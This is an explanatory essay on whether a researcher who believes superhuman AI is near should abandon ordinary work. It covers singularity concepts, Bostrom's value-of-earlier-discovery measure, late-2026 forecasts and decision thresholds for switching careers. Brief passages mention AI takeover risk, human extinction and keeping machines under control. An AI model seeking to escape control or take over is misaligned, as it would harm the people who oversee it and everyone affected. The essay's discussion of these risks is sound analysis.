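# Should a researcher drop other work if a technological singularity is believed imminent? The question, and the gap between stated belief and action

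## What is the question, and what does it mean to believe the singularity is imminent?

The technological singularity is the hypothetical arrival of machine intelligence far beyond the human level, after which technology and society change too fast or too deeply for current plans to remain valid. Some researchers think it is close. For example, a chemist might put the chance of superhuman AI within five years at 60%, yet carry on with a ten-year project she has just begun on a new family of catalysts. By her own estimate, machines that can outthink everyone in her field will probably arrive before the project is half done.

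Does the belief give her a reason to stop the project, or only to reshape it? If she changes nothing, does she really believe the 60%? The answers depend on exactly what she believes, and the idea of a singularity has covered several different beliefs since the 1960s.

### Three ideas under one name

The mechanism comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good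 thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he had guessed 1978 and drawn the consequence that bears on the chemist: machines would take on the hardest problems of science, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat".

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the term "singularity", though he credited it to John von Neumann, who had used it in conversation in the 1950s. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, and described a point past which the old models of the world stop working. He thought science-fiction writers had noticed it first, when their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future.

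The inventor Ray Kurzweil describes the singularity as a period in which technical change becomes so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book on the subject, Kurzweil (2005) bases this on a long acceleration in progress. By his models the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the world would get twenty years' worth of progress (at the rate of the year 2000) by 2014 and another twenty years' worth in the seven years after that. He also holds that understanding the singularity changes how a person sees their own life, and he calls someone who has thought that through a "singularitarian". The chemist believes the singularity is imminent but has so far not changed how they live.

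In a 2007 piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were mixing these ideas together, and he separated them. Each has a modest form and a strong one.

- *Steady acceleration.* Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In the strong form, progress follows smooth curves and one can read dates off them.
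- *Unpredictability.* Minds smarter than ours will make a future stranger than most science fiction. In the strong form nobody can predict it at all, just as nobody can say where a chess program will move without playing at its level.
- *Intelligence explosion.* This is Good's feedback loop. In the strong form each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, and machine intelligence shoots far past the human level before it meets a physical limit.

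The modest forms of these claims support one another, but the strong forms conflict. For example, extending a smooth curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, contradicts both the claim that the future is unknowable and the claim that progress will suddenly speed up.

Under steady acceleration, the chemist has a timetable and can plan a shorter project around it. Under an intelligence explosion, the years beforehand may look fairly normal; Vinge imagined that even the researchers who set it off would be surprised, having thought they were only adjusting some parameters. Its speed then depends on which parts of the feedback loop machines can carry out themselves. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes better software, which has the shortest delays, from better chip designs and from more chip production, which requires new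 factories. Strong unpredictability, unlike the others, weakens the case for doing anything in response. If nobody can know what the world will be like afterwards, the chemist cannot know that her catalysts will be useless in it, or that whatever she did instead would help.

### Probabilities, dates and outcomes

Believing that the singularity is imminent means assigning probabilities to when it will arrive. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The chemist's credence in superhuman AI within five years is 0.6. Her timeline is her whole probability distribution over the arrival date, and the 0.6 figure leaves most of it unspecified.

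Suppose she thinks the chance of superhuman AI arriving is the same every year. Then she has a 40% chance of getting through the first five years without it and a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% chance of getting through all ten. If she instead thinks that present methods will either succeed within five years or stall for decades, her chance of finishing the project before superhuman AI arrives stays near 40%, two and a half times as high. She would give the same answer in both cases to a survey that asked about the next five years.

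Vinge gave fixed dates because he had heard the complaint that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, chose 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, that date seems to rest largely on extrapolating computer hardware, combined with a guess at how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society. Here, "imminent" means expected with substantial probability within the span of a current project or career stage, about ten years or less. By that definition, Vinge did not quite think the singularity was imminent in 1993, and Kurzweil certainly did not in 2005.

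The meaning of a stated probability also depends on which event it refers to. A machine that beats experts at desk work could exist for some years before society changes beyond recognition, so a 60% credence in superhuman AI does not imply a 60% credence in the singularity.

The chemist also can't tell from a date what kind of change to prepare for. Kurzweil calls the coming epoch neither utopian nor dystopian, but he expects people to gain control over their own mortality. If things go that well, the catalysts will be developed anyway, and her project is worth whatever the world gains by having them a few years sooner. Vinge listed human extinction among the possibilities, and thought it might not be the scariest one. If extinction is the danger, nobody will be around to use the catalysts, and she has strong reason to spend her time on anything she can do to make it less likely. Machines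 could also take over much of research and her skills could lose their market price, while people and factories carry on and still need catalysts. She would then have the same reasons as any worker in a changing industry to finish the useful part early and to avoid staking the next decade on a skill that is about to become cheap.

### The argument for dropping other work

The case for stopping can be laid out in four premises.

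1. The singularity is likely soon.
2. It will make the results of ordinary research worthless or trivially available.
3. Something else the researcher could do now matters far more.
4. One should do what matters most.

So the researcher should leave the ordinary work and switch.

Premises 3 and 4 are enough for the conclusion on their own. A moralist could use them to argue that the chemist should switch to malaria research, without mentioning AI. Premises 1 and 2 give new support to premise 3. If the singularity is near, the chemist's old project loses much of its value, and any attempt to influence the outcome has to happen in the few years that remain.

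Many people reject the first premise, that the singularity is likely soon. Some expect the same machines decades later. Others doubt that such machines are possible, or expect progress to level off. In Vinge's account of that last case, hardware performance would flatten out if engineers could not automate the design work needed to improve it, and people would see a golden age that was also an end of progress. Still others think the chance is real but too small to call likely.

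The claim that ordinary results will become worthless or trivial was challenged as early as 1962, when an editor of the volume that carried Good's essay added a note saying that some problems might resist even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time. Human scientists, the note said, might keep an advantage where the clues come from experiences nobody can translate into machine language. The editor's example was psychical research. Some observations can also only be made at the time, since a machine built in 2032 cannot measure a coral reef as it was in 2027. Other critics argue that a result can do good in the years before the machines arrive, or that research has value beyond its results.

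Premise 3 combines two claims, that some other work matters far more and that this particular researcher could do it. Vinge's views give the premise mixed support. He argued that competition makes the singularity unstoppable if it is possible at all, since any country that forbids the technology only ensures that someone else gets it first. Yet he also thought people could still set the initial conditions, as a small push can start an avalanche, though he admitted that it may be unclear which push is the right one. The chemist might agree that making AI safe is the most important work in the world and still doubt that a chemist could help.

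Those who reject premise 4 can still accept the first three. They hold that morality leaves people room for their own projects and for promises they have already made, such as those to students, even when something more important is happening elsewhere. Other people accept all four premises but don't change their work, perhaps because they keep the belief separate from their daily decisions.

### Where AI progress and forecasts stand in late 2026

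For most of its history, this argument had little effect on how people worked. That has changed, mainly because there is now evidence that a weak form of Good's loop is running. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, studied research inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, using internal performance data, staff surveys and interviews with roughly fifteen employees. According to Lorica's summary of the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and growth in computing power does not explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

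The factor of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is less informative about messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Other work supports the general direction. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April by the research group Epoch AI, used different data and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's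 own early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

The shortest published timelines moved at once. The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without it. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive distribution in their model had given under a 4% chance of so large a speed-up so soon. They published the update quickly and warned that the modelling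 might contain errors.

So even full-time forecasters' timelines can shift a good deal within one year of a ten-year project. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. After the METR report, others went further. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. It also has a section on the many sceptics.

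Broader panels expect all this much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey on when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning, roughly, a system that outperforms strong professionals in every desk occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a median date of 2050. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives a rough estimate of about one chance in five by 2039. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, gave a median date of 2047. Experts also gave, on average, an 11% chance that AI's effect on society by 2040 would reach the top level of the survey's scale, the rise of humans, which is the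 same comparison Vinge had used.

These answers predate the METR report, and such panels have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. The experts' median forecast for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, measured by the time a human expert needs. Before the survey closed, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts predicted much less progress than the leaders of AI companies, who were warning of imminent superintelligence. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress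 than occurred, experts somewhat slower, and the heads of AI companies a little faster. Eighteen months is a short period to judge by, and Good's 1978 guess shows that a clever man can also badly overestimate progress. The chemist's 60% within five years is far higher than any of the panel's forecasts in the spring, but probably lower than what Lifland and colleagues would say now.

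## Does research lose its value if a machine will soon do it better?

The argument for dropping other work depends on ordinary results becoming worthless or trivially available once the machines arrive, which are different outcomes. Any pharmacy can supply penicillin today, but that doesn't diminish its benefit to the people it cured in the 1940s. Likewise, if a machine can produce a theorem or a catalyst on request in 2032, any good the human version did before then still counts. The human discoverer loses credit only for the benefits after that date.

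How much value remains in the research depends on how one values a discovery. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a way to do this in chapter 15 of *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on machines that far surpass human minds.

### Bostrom on the timing of discoveries

The chapter opens with a joke from one of Bostrom's colleagues, who likes to say that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows two things about the winner: "that he was capable of accomplishing something important, and that he didn't." Bostrom calls it harsh but thinks there is some truth in it. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) quotes the passage at length in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* and asks angry colleagues to keep reading, because Bostrom does not go on to say that the medallists' theorems are unimportant.

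Bostrom says that a discovery moves the arrival of information from a later date to an earlier one. Its value is therefore the value of having the information sooner, which can be far smaller than the value of the information itself. If somebody else was about to solve the problem anyway, the first solver may have shown great skill and still have done the world little good. Bostrom allows that having a solution slightly sooner can matter enormously, most plausibly when people use it at once, either for practical ends or as a foundation for further theory. In the second case, the further theory has to be both important and urgent. The gain in time also has to be compared with what a researcher of that ability could have done on another problem. Bostrom suggests that some Fields Medals may mark a life spent on the wrong problem, one whose main attraction was that it was famously hard.

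Bostrom brings AI into the argument only when he turns to the "eternal questions" of philosophy and fundamental science. A superintelligence would answer these better than present thinkers can, and so would people with moderately enhanced minds. He therefore proposes postponing some of them for a while and working in the meantime to make it likelier that there will be more competent successors to answer them. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 29* summarises this as choosing time-sensitive problems over timeless ones, with AI safety as the example of a problem where an early answer matters a lot.

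Bostrom limits the claim considerably in a footnote. He suggests that "at the margin", meaning given how many people already work on each thing, some of the best minds might want to move to theoretical problems where a slightly earlier answer makes a difference. He is not suggesting that nobody should do pure mathematics or philosophy, or that these are especially wasteful by the standards of academia or society at large, and he thinks it is probably very good that some people follow their curiosity without any thought of usefulness. The argument for dropping other work applies to anyone who believes a singularity is imminent, so it goes much further than Bostrom did.

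### Counting the years

Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem in 2030 that others would have proved in 2046. By Bostrom's measure she has given the world 16 years of having it. If machines would have proved it in 2032, she has given the world two. If she has a credence of 60% in the machines arriving on that date, and otherwise expects none before 2046, the expected gain is

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 16 = 7.6 years.

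That is a little under half of the original 16, and well above zero. Another way to get the same number is to add up, for each year after 2030, the probability that the theorem would still be missing. That probability is 1 for the first two years and 0.4 for the next fourteen, which gives 2 + 5.6 = 7.6. This second method works however the probability is spread over the dates.

Most of the expected gain, 6.4 of the 7.6 years, comes from the case in which the machines do not arrive. Someone who believes in a near singularity and proves theorems anyway is therefore mostly insuring against being wrong. At 90% credence in a near singularity, the expected gain drops to 3.4 years.

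The chemist from the opening section does much worse, because her project takes ten years and machines may finish it first. Suppose she would have her catalysts in 2036, other chemists would have them in 2046, and machines would find them immediately on arrival. Without machines, her work would give the world the catalysts ten years sooner. If her 60% probability that machines arrive within five years reflects the same chance every year, she has only a 16% chance of finishing first, and even then machines will probably arrive before 2046. Her expected gain is about nine months. If she thinks instead that present methods will either succeed within five years or stall for decades, her expected gain is 0.4 × 10 = 4 years. The project therefore loses between 60% and 93% of its value under the same stated belief, mostly because the result is due so late.

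All of this assumes that every year of having a result is equally valuable, which is often false. If a disease kills 10,000 people a year and machines would find a treatment in 2032, finding it in 2030 saves 20,000 lives instead of 160,000. The proportion lost is the same as for the theorem, but saving 20,000 lives is still an excellent reason to finish the work. A reader commenting on Häggström's post gave ebola treatments and new antibiotics as examples where it is clear when people need the result, and said that for most research it is not clear at all.

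A method for keeping advanced AI under control has a deadline. If the machines arrive in 2032, the method may be vital if found in 2030 but worthless if found in 2033. If they don't arrive before 2046, other researchers will have found it by then, so finding it early adds little. This work therefore gets its value from the 60% case, while the theorem gets most of its value from the 40% case. Believing that the machines will arrive soon lowers the value of working on the theorem but raises the value of working on the safety method, at least if weaker machines don't find the method first.

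At the other extreme are results with no near use. If nobody will apply a certain theorem until 2060, proving it in 2030 rather than 2046 has no practical value, with or without machines. A critic could therefore argue that the mathematician should stop without mentioning AI. Her earlier proof does give people more years of knowing the theorem for its own sake, if that is worth something. The gain is again 16 years without the machines and two with them. Those two years of human readers would still have happened even if the machines end in catastrophe.

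The calculation does not cover observations like those of the coral reef, which nobody can make later.

In pure mathematics, 2032 already looks late. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found working with the company's model Claude. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Alpöge published a computer-checkable version of 17 million lines the same day. Häggström (2026), in *A paradigm shift in mathematics*, had already made a guess about more ordinary work in May: within six to twelve months, any doctoral student would be able to produce an acceptable thesis in a week. If he was right, a student who proves a routine thesis result now makes it available months sooner at most, rather than several years sooner as in the past.

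### Two proofs of one conjecture

Häggström defends Bostrom's measure, but he also found an odd problem with it. His example concerns the cheapest way to assign n workers to n jobs, one each, when the cost of giving a particular worker a particular job is drawn at random from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The physicist Giorgio Parisi conjectured in 1998 that the average total cost is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which is 1.25 for two workers and approaches π²/6, about 1.64, as n grows. Svante Linusson and Johan Wästlund, friends of Häggström's, announced a proof on the same day that Chandra Nair, Balaji Prabhakar and Mayank Sharma announced another, which used a different approach.

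Häggström makes three simplifying assumptions: the two groups worked independently (which he calls almost true), a second proof adds nothing to the first (plainly false), and without either group the proof would have taken another ten years (pure speculation). Under these assumptions, each group's paper is worthless by Bostrom's measure, because the world would have had a proof that day without Linusson and Wästlund's paper, and likewise without the other. Yet together the papers brought the proof forward by ten years. A whole can be worth more than its parts when each part is incomplete, like a hot dog without a bun, but each of these papers contained a complete proof.

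Researchers have repeatedly proved the same important theorem independently at almost the same time. Lipton (2011), in *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?*, lists five such pairs, including Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin, and Steve Cook and Leonid Levin.

In *The Function of Prizes*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson accepts that each of two simultaneous discoverers contributes almost nothing. His example is the proof about prime numbers that Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős reached in 1949. On this view, prizes meant to speed up research should reward neither, so that researchers have a reason to coordinate rather than duplicate each other's work. A commenter replied that nobody can fix the number of solutions in advance. Sometimes two teams succeed and sometimes none does, so if funders cut back until duplicates never happen, they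 will more often get no solution at all.

The commenter's point removes most of the paradox for anyone deciding what to work on. Before the announcement, Linusson and Wästlund could not know that another team would finish that day. If they were sure of their own proof and gave the other team a 50% chance, their expected contribution was 0.5 × 10 = 5 years. Credit can be divided afterwards using the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each party adds over all the orders in which the parties could have come. Each team adds ten years if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each gets five. A comment on the forum post *Leading the parade* suggests judging a contribution by how many people could have made the discovery. That commenter doubts that more than about five people around Newton's time could have come up with calculus, so the fact that two of them did is weak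 evidence that neither mattered.

The puzzle doesn't help much when a researcher's rival is a machine. The work of each Parisi team looks worthless only when measured against the other's, and if both teams had stopped, the world would have waited ten years. A mathematician deciding whether to carry on can't affect whether the machine arrives in 2032. If it does, she has gained two years and there is no missing value to share out. The puzzle does expose a weakness in the other date, 2046, when other mathematicians would prove the theorem, because that date assumes they keep working. If every mathematician drops the problem because machines will probably solve it, and progress on the machines then stalls, nobody will have a proof in 2046. The work of those who continue therefore becomes more valuable as more people follow the argument for dropping other work.

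Linusson and Wästlund's *A proof of a conjecture of Buck, Chan and Robbins* combines their earlier method with another group's to prove a more general result. This gave a proof of Parisi's formula that they describe as shorter, simpler and far more illuminating than their first. Two proofs of the formula already existed by then. If the later work was still worth doing, then mathematicians want something besides knowing that a statement is true.

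### Later work and new questions

The reader who brought up ebola, whom Häggström addresses as Bo, complained more broadly that results do good in combination with other results, and that nobody can foresee the combinations. Google's original search method relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which was by then about a century old. Google would have been no worse off if the theorem had come fifty years later, but a delay of two hundred years would have mattered. Fermat's little theorem was more than three centuries old before it was used in cryptography. Bo asked who could analyse such a process and say what must be done now and what can wait.

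Häggström agreed that the problem is horribly complex, but pointed out that researchers judge which problems matter more all the time. Someone with no view on this could not choose between working on the Riemann hypothesis and working out whether some arbitrary interval contains an odd or even number of primes. People make decisions under uncertainty in the rest of life, and they have to do so here.

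The reply seems right but incomplete. The search example fits Bostrom's measure, which counts a fifty-year delay as no loss and a two-hundred-year delay as a large one. Bo's objection is really that the measure is too hard to apply. A near singularity makes it easier to apply, though, with a result Bo would not like. If machines can prove anything people can from 2032, a theorem proved in 2030 that finds an unforeseen use in 2120 would be available by then anyway. The only benefit of proving it in 2030 is what people build on it in the first two years.

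Research can still be valuable in the time before machines do it better. In the economic model in *A Quest for Knowledge*, one benefit of a discovery is that it sharpens people's guesses about neighbouring questions, and the benefit is largest when the discovery lies at an intermediate distance from what they already know. Such a result can redirect a whole field within months. Research done now may also be useful after machines take over, since models learn from what people have written. According to *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026), practitioners report that training on published papers and forums gave disappointing results, and that AI companies had to commission new material from mathematicians. The objection that discoveries support other work therefore still holds for results that people or machines will build on soon. For distant, unforeseen uses, it holds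 only if the singularity fails to come.

Bo drew a second lesson from the same examples. The valuable step in Google's case was seeing that ranking web pages was an interesting question to which an old theorem applied. AI that is told to prove a given conjecture would not supply that step. Mathematicians have made similar points. William Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), complained that the popular picture of mathematicians deducing theorems from definitions does not explain where the questions come from. David Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), writes that the hard part of what he considers his second-best theorem was sensing that something like it should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state. The proof took a few pages. One of those definitions later became the key to his solution of a well-known conjecture, which brought him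 far more prestige.

Posing questions may well matter more than answering them, but that does not refute Bostrom. His measure also applies to questions, and it often favours them. Dozens of people race to settle a famous conjecture, and the winner may be ahead by a year. Far fewer people are likely to be close to inventing the same definition. The objection does show that the measure needs two dates, one for when machines can answer any well-posed question and one for when they can pose good ones. Suppose these dates are 2032 and 2040. If someone introduces a concept in 2030 that other people would have reached in 2046, it arrives ten years early instead of two.

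It is hard to say how far apart the two dates are. According to *AI in mathematics 2026* (2026), a post by a postdoctoral researcher in Madrid, mathematicians were still saying in the middle of the year that AI could execute but not decide direction. Collas wrote in August that no system yet chose which definitions were worth making, but that he would not bet against it happening. *On chess and mathematics* (Häggström, 2026) goes further and reports an argument by the blogger Fernando Borretti. Borretti considered the roles that mathematicians hope to keep, such as directing the machines, teaching their results and deciding which results become part of the canon, and found no convincing reason why AI should not become superhuman at each of them. Häggström thinks Borretti is more likely right than wrong, though AI development could hit a ceiling first. The objection about questions therefore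 holds for perhaps a few more years for researchers who are good at posing them, and it offers little to those whose skill is settling other people's conjectures.

### Understanding as the product

The remaining objection denies that research delivers information at all. Thurston says mathematicians are "finding ways for *people* to understand and think about mathematics". He compares a stock of theorems to the printout of the first 10,000 primes that beginners with a computer produce and then discover they did not want. Many mathematicians were unhappy when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a massive computation. According to Thurston, few of them doubted the result, but they wanted a proof that people could understand. Collas restates the position for 2026, arguing that theorems are a by-product of work whose real product is human understanding, so machines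 that produce theorems with almost no effort reduce the value of only the by-product.

Häggström anticipated a version of this in 2014, when he looked for the best objection to Bostrom he could find. He suggested that the main value of a mathematical discovery might lie in the process that leads to it, and that this process might have to be carried out by an ordinary human, with no enhancement beyond education and caffeine. He then rejected the idea as arbitrary and "more than a little anthropochauvinistic", meaning prejudiced in favour of humans. Audiences may prefer songs and novels by people, and he enjoys games between chess masters far more than games between programs that play better. But almost nobody except professional mathematicians can enjoy Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so justifying mathematics by its process comes close to asking taxpayers to fund mathematicians'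 pleasure.

In his 2026 essay on chess, he argues that the game has flourished for nearly thirty years alongside machines that play it better because people care about who is playing. By contrast, he says, society pays for mathematics mainly because engineers and scientists use it, and people crossing a bridge don't care who did the calculations as long as it stays up. Calling mathematics an art does not help much, since its audience is even smaller than opera's.

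These replies work well against a request for public money, but less well against the claim that understanding is valuable, which could be true even if voters declined to pay for it. When a commenter in 2014 objected that theorems are only a spin-off of the effort to understand, Häggström agreed that progress is more than theorems. But he asked whether it still matters that unenhanced humans do the rest, such as organising knowledge and passing it on to other sciences. It is hard to see why it should matter for those tasks. Understanding is different because nobody can have it for someone else. A machine that understands topology perfectly leaves its users as ignorant of it as before. Collas stipulates that by understanding he means human understanding, and sets aside whether machines could have their own. A critic can fairly say that this assumes the conclusion if the question is who advances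 knowledge, but not if the question is what people get out of knowledge.

So the objection holds, but it supports less than its defenders want. People can understand what they did not discover, as students of calculus do. If the product of research is understanding, then studying, explaining and simplifying will keep their value after 2032, but racing to be first will not. The Oxford mathematician András Juhász makes the same distinction in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), where he says that people should preserve their ability to understand and explore mathematics but should not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. Whether reading a machine's account can give someone as deep an understanding as struggling with open problems is partly an empirical question, and the answer may depend on how good machines become at teaching. How much the struggle itself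 is worth to the person who goes through it, apart from what it produces, is a separate question.

Thurston's essay also raises a problem for Bostrom's proposal to postpone the eternal questions. Much of a field's knowledge is not in its papers. Thurston describes groups of mathematicians who keep ideas alive among themselves for years, while newcomers who learn from the written record take it more literally and pick up the formalism without the thinking behind it. If such a group breaks up to wait for the machines and they arrive later than expected, its successors can't simply resume where it stopped. In his footnote, Bostrom asks only that a few gifted people leave, which would probably do a field little harm of this kind. If everyone who shared the chemist's 60% estimate left at once, some fields might have to be rebuilt from their papers.

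## How much should the belief change what a researcher does?

Even if a near singularity takes most of the value out of a project, the researcher may have no reason to stop, because she may have nothing better to do. The argument for dropping other work supplies a reason with premise 3, that something else she could do matters far more, and premise 4, that one should do what matters most. She can test both premises with a standard rule from decision theory. She lists the futures she thinks possible and estimates, for each, how much more good she would do by switching than by staying. She multiplies each difference by the probability she gives that future, adds the results, and subtracts the value of the skill, time, income, standing and unfinished results she would lose by switching, whichever future comes. If the total is positive, she should switch.

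### A threshold for switching

Suppose the chemist could leave her catalysts for work on AI safety. If the singularity comes before her ten-year project ends, she does 3 units more good by having switched. If it doesn't, she does 4 units less, because the world could have used the catalysts and her safety work was premature. Moving costs 1 unit in either case. With a credence of p in the singularity, the switch is worth

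3p − 4(1 − p) − 1 = 7p − 5

units, which is positive only if p is above 5/7, or about 71%. At 60% it comes to −0.8, so she should stay.

But her 60% covers five years, and the project takes ten. If she thinks the chance is the same every year, her credence for the ten years is 84%, the switch is worth +0.88, and she should switch. If she thinks present methods will either succeed within five years or stall for decades, her credence stays near 60% and she should stay. The loss from switching itself also matters, although it is the smallest of the three figures. Without it, the threshold would be 4/7, or 57%, and she should switch on either view.

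In general, the threshold is the loss plus the switching cost, divided by the gain plus the loss. The figures below are only illustrative, but they show how much the threshold can vary.

| Researcher and move | Gain if it comes | Loss if it doesn't | Switching cost | Switch above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemist, to AI safety | 3 | 4 | 1 | 71% |
| Student who has not yet specialised | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
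| Mid-career biologist, retraining as a programmer | 1.5 | 4 | 2 | never |
| The same biologist, moving to pandemic detection | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 38% |
| Computer-security specialist, moving to the protection of AI systems | 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 31% |

The formula gives the retraining biologist a threshold of 109%, so she would lose more than she gained by moving even if she were certain of the singularity. Yet she should take the job in pandemic detection at a credence well below the chemist's. The student gives up little by moving, but her threshold is still 50% because she doesn't have much to offer yet.

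Premise 3 is true for some people who hold the belief and false for others, because the rule counts only the difference each person would make. Premise 4 still holds if "what matters most" means the work through which the researcher can expect to do the most good. She can count breaking a promise to her doctoral students as a downside of switching, unless she thinks the promise binds her regardless of how much good breaking it would do.

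The security specialist should move even though she thinks the singularity probably won't come. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the general point in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* with the example of a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't carry on as if it won't erupt just because experts also find that outcome credible.

Some people choose the option they would regret least. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview, lists this among the common mistakes, and the chemist's figures show why. If she stays and the singularity comes, she loses 3 − 1 = 2 units compared with switching. If she switches and it doesn't come, she loses 4 + 1 = 5 units compared with staying. To minimise her worst possible regret, she would therefore stay even at a credence of 99%, because the method doesn't use probabilities.

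### Who should move, and to what

Economists say that a person has a comparative advantage in a job if they give up less to do it than others would. Suppose a mathematician could produce eight theorems a year or four results in AI safety, while a programmer could produce one theorem or three safety results. The mathematician is better at both, but gives up two theorems for each safety result, while the programmer gives up only a third of a theorem. The programmer should therefore move to safety once a safety result is worth more than a third of a theorem, and the mathematician once it is worth more than two. So as a near singularity becomes more credible and theorems lose value, researchers should move in order, starting with those who give up the least for each safety result.

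How much a newcomer adds depends on how many people already work on the problem. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The author based these numbers mostly on organisations' team pages, LinkedIn and published output. A commenter noticed that the estimates for past years keep going up and suspects that the true current numbers are 50 to 100% higher. Even at twice the estimated size, the field would be smaller than the Human Genome Project, which the author puts at roughly 3,000 researchers.

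A newcomer probably adds more to a small field than to a large one. A commenter on *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* thinks being one researcher among 300 is more useful than being one among 1,500. If progress rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, a newcomer to the smaller field adds five times as much. Dividing a field's achievement equally among its members would therefore overstate what a newcomer adds. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* gives the research community a 10% chance of averting a disaster that would otherwise happen, and divides that by the number of people in it. As a commenter objected, the first 500 researchers probably contribute much more than the next 500. Suppose 1,000 researchers have a 10% chance of success and 500 would have had 7%. All 1,000 then add an average of 0.01 percentage points each, but the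 second 500 add an average of only 0.006.

A field can be short of people even when many people apply for its jobs. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the career advice organisation he co-founded, Benjamin Todd concedes that many of these jobs draw a lot of applicants per place. If the chemist takes a post that someone almost as good would have filled, she adds only the difference between their work, plus whatever the other candidate does instead. But Todd also says that METR, the evaluator whose findings have moved forecasts so much, had told him it had about 30 excellent projects and enough staff for one or two of them in the next quarter.

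The researcher also needs to have something useful to do. Todd says that organisations working on AI risk often report that their greatest shortage is in operations staff, who handle work such as management, hiring and accounting, and that they need lawyers, economists and writers as well as programmers. He has seen people make the move within months, usually through a short course, many conversations and a fellowship or trial project. 80,000 Hours exists to encourage such moves, so its examples probably lean towards the ones that worked, but they still weaken the objection that only a computer scientist could help.

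The chemist could also act on her belief without resigning. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon* suggests that people who can't change career now could donate, spread clear thinking about the issue or prepare to move later. Giving away a tenth of her salary wouldn't reduce her skills or standing, so the threshold for donating is far lower than for resigning. Todd has noticed that many people who call AI the most pressing problem give their money to malaria charities. He thinks it makes sense to work on one problem and fund another only if the returns to money and to labour differ extremely.

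### When the work would count

The worked example uses a single gain for the singularity, but the gain depends on the date. The same year of work can do a lot of good if the singularity comes soon and very little if it comes late. People in this debate call the good someone can do in a given future their leverage, and they multiply it by the probability of that future.

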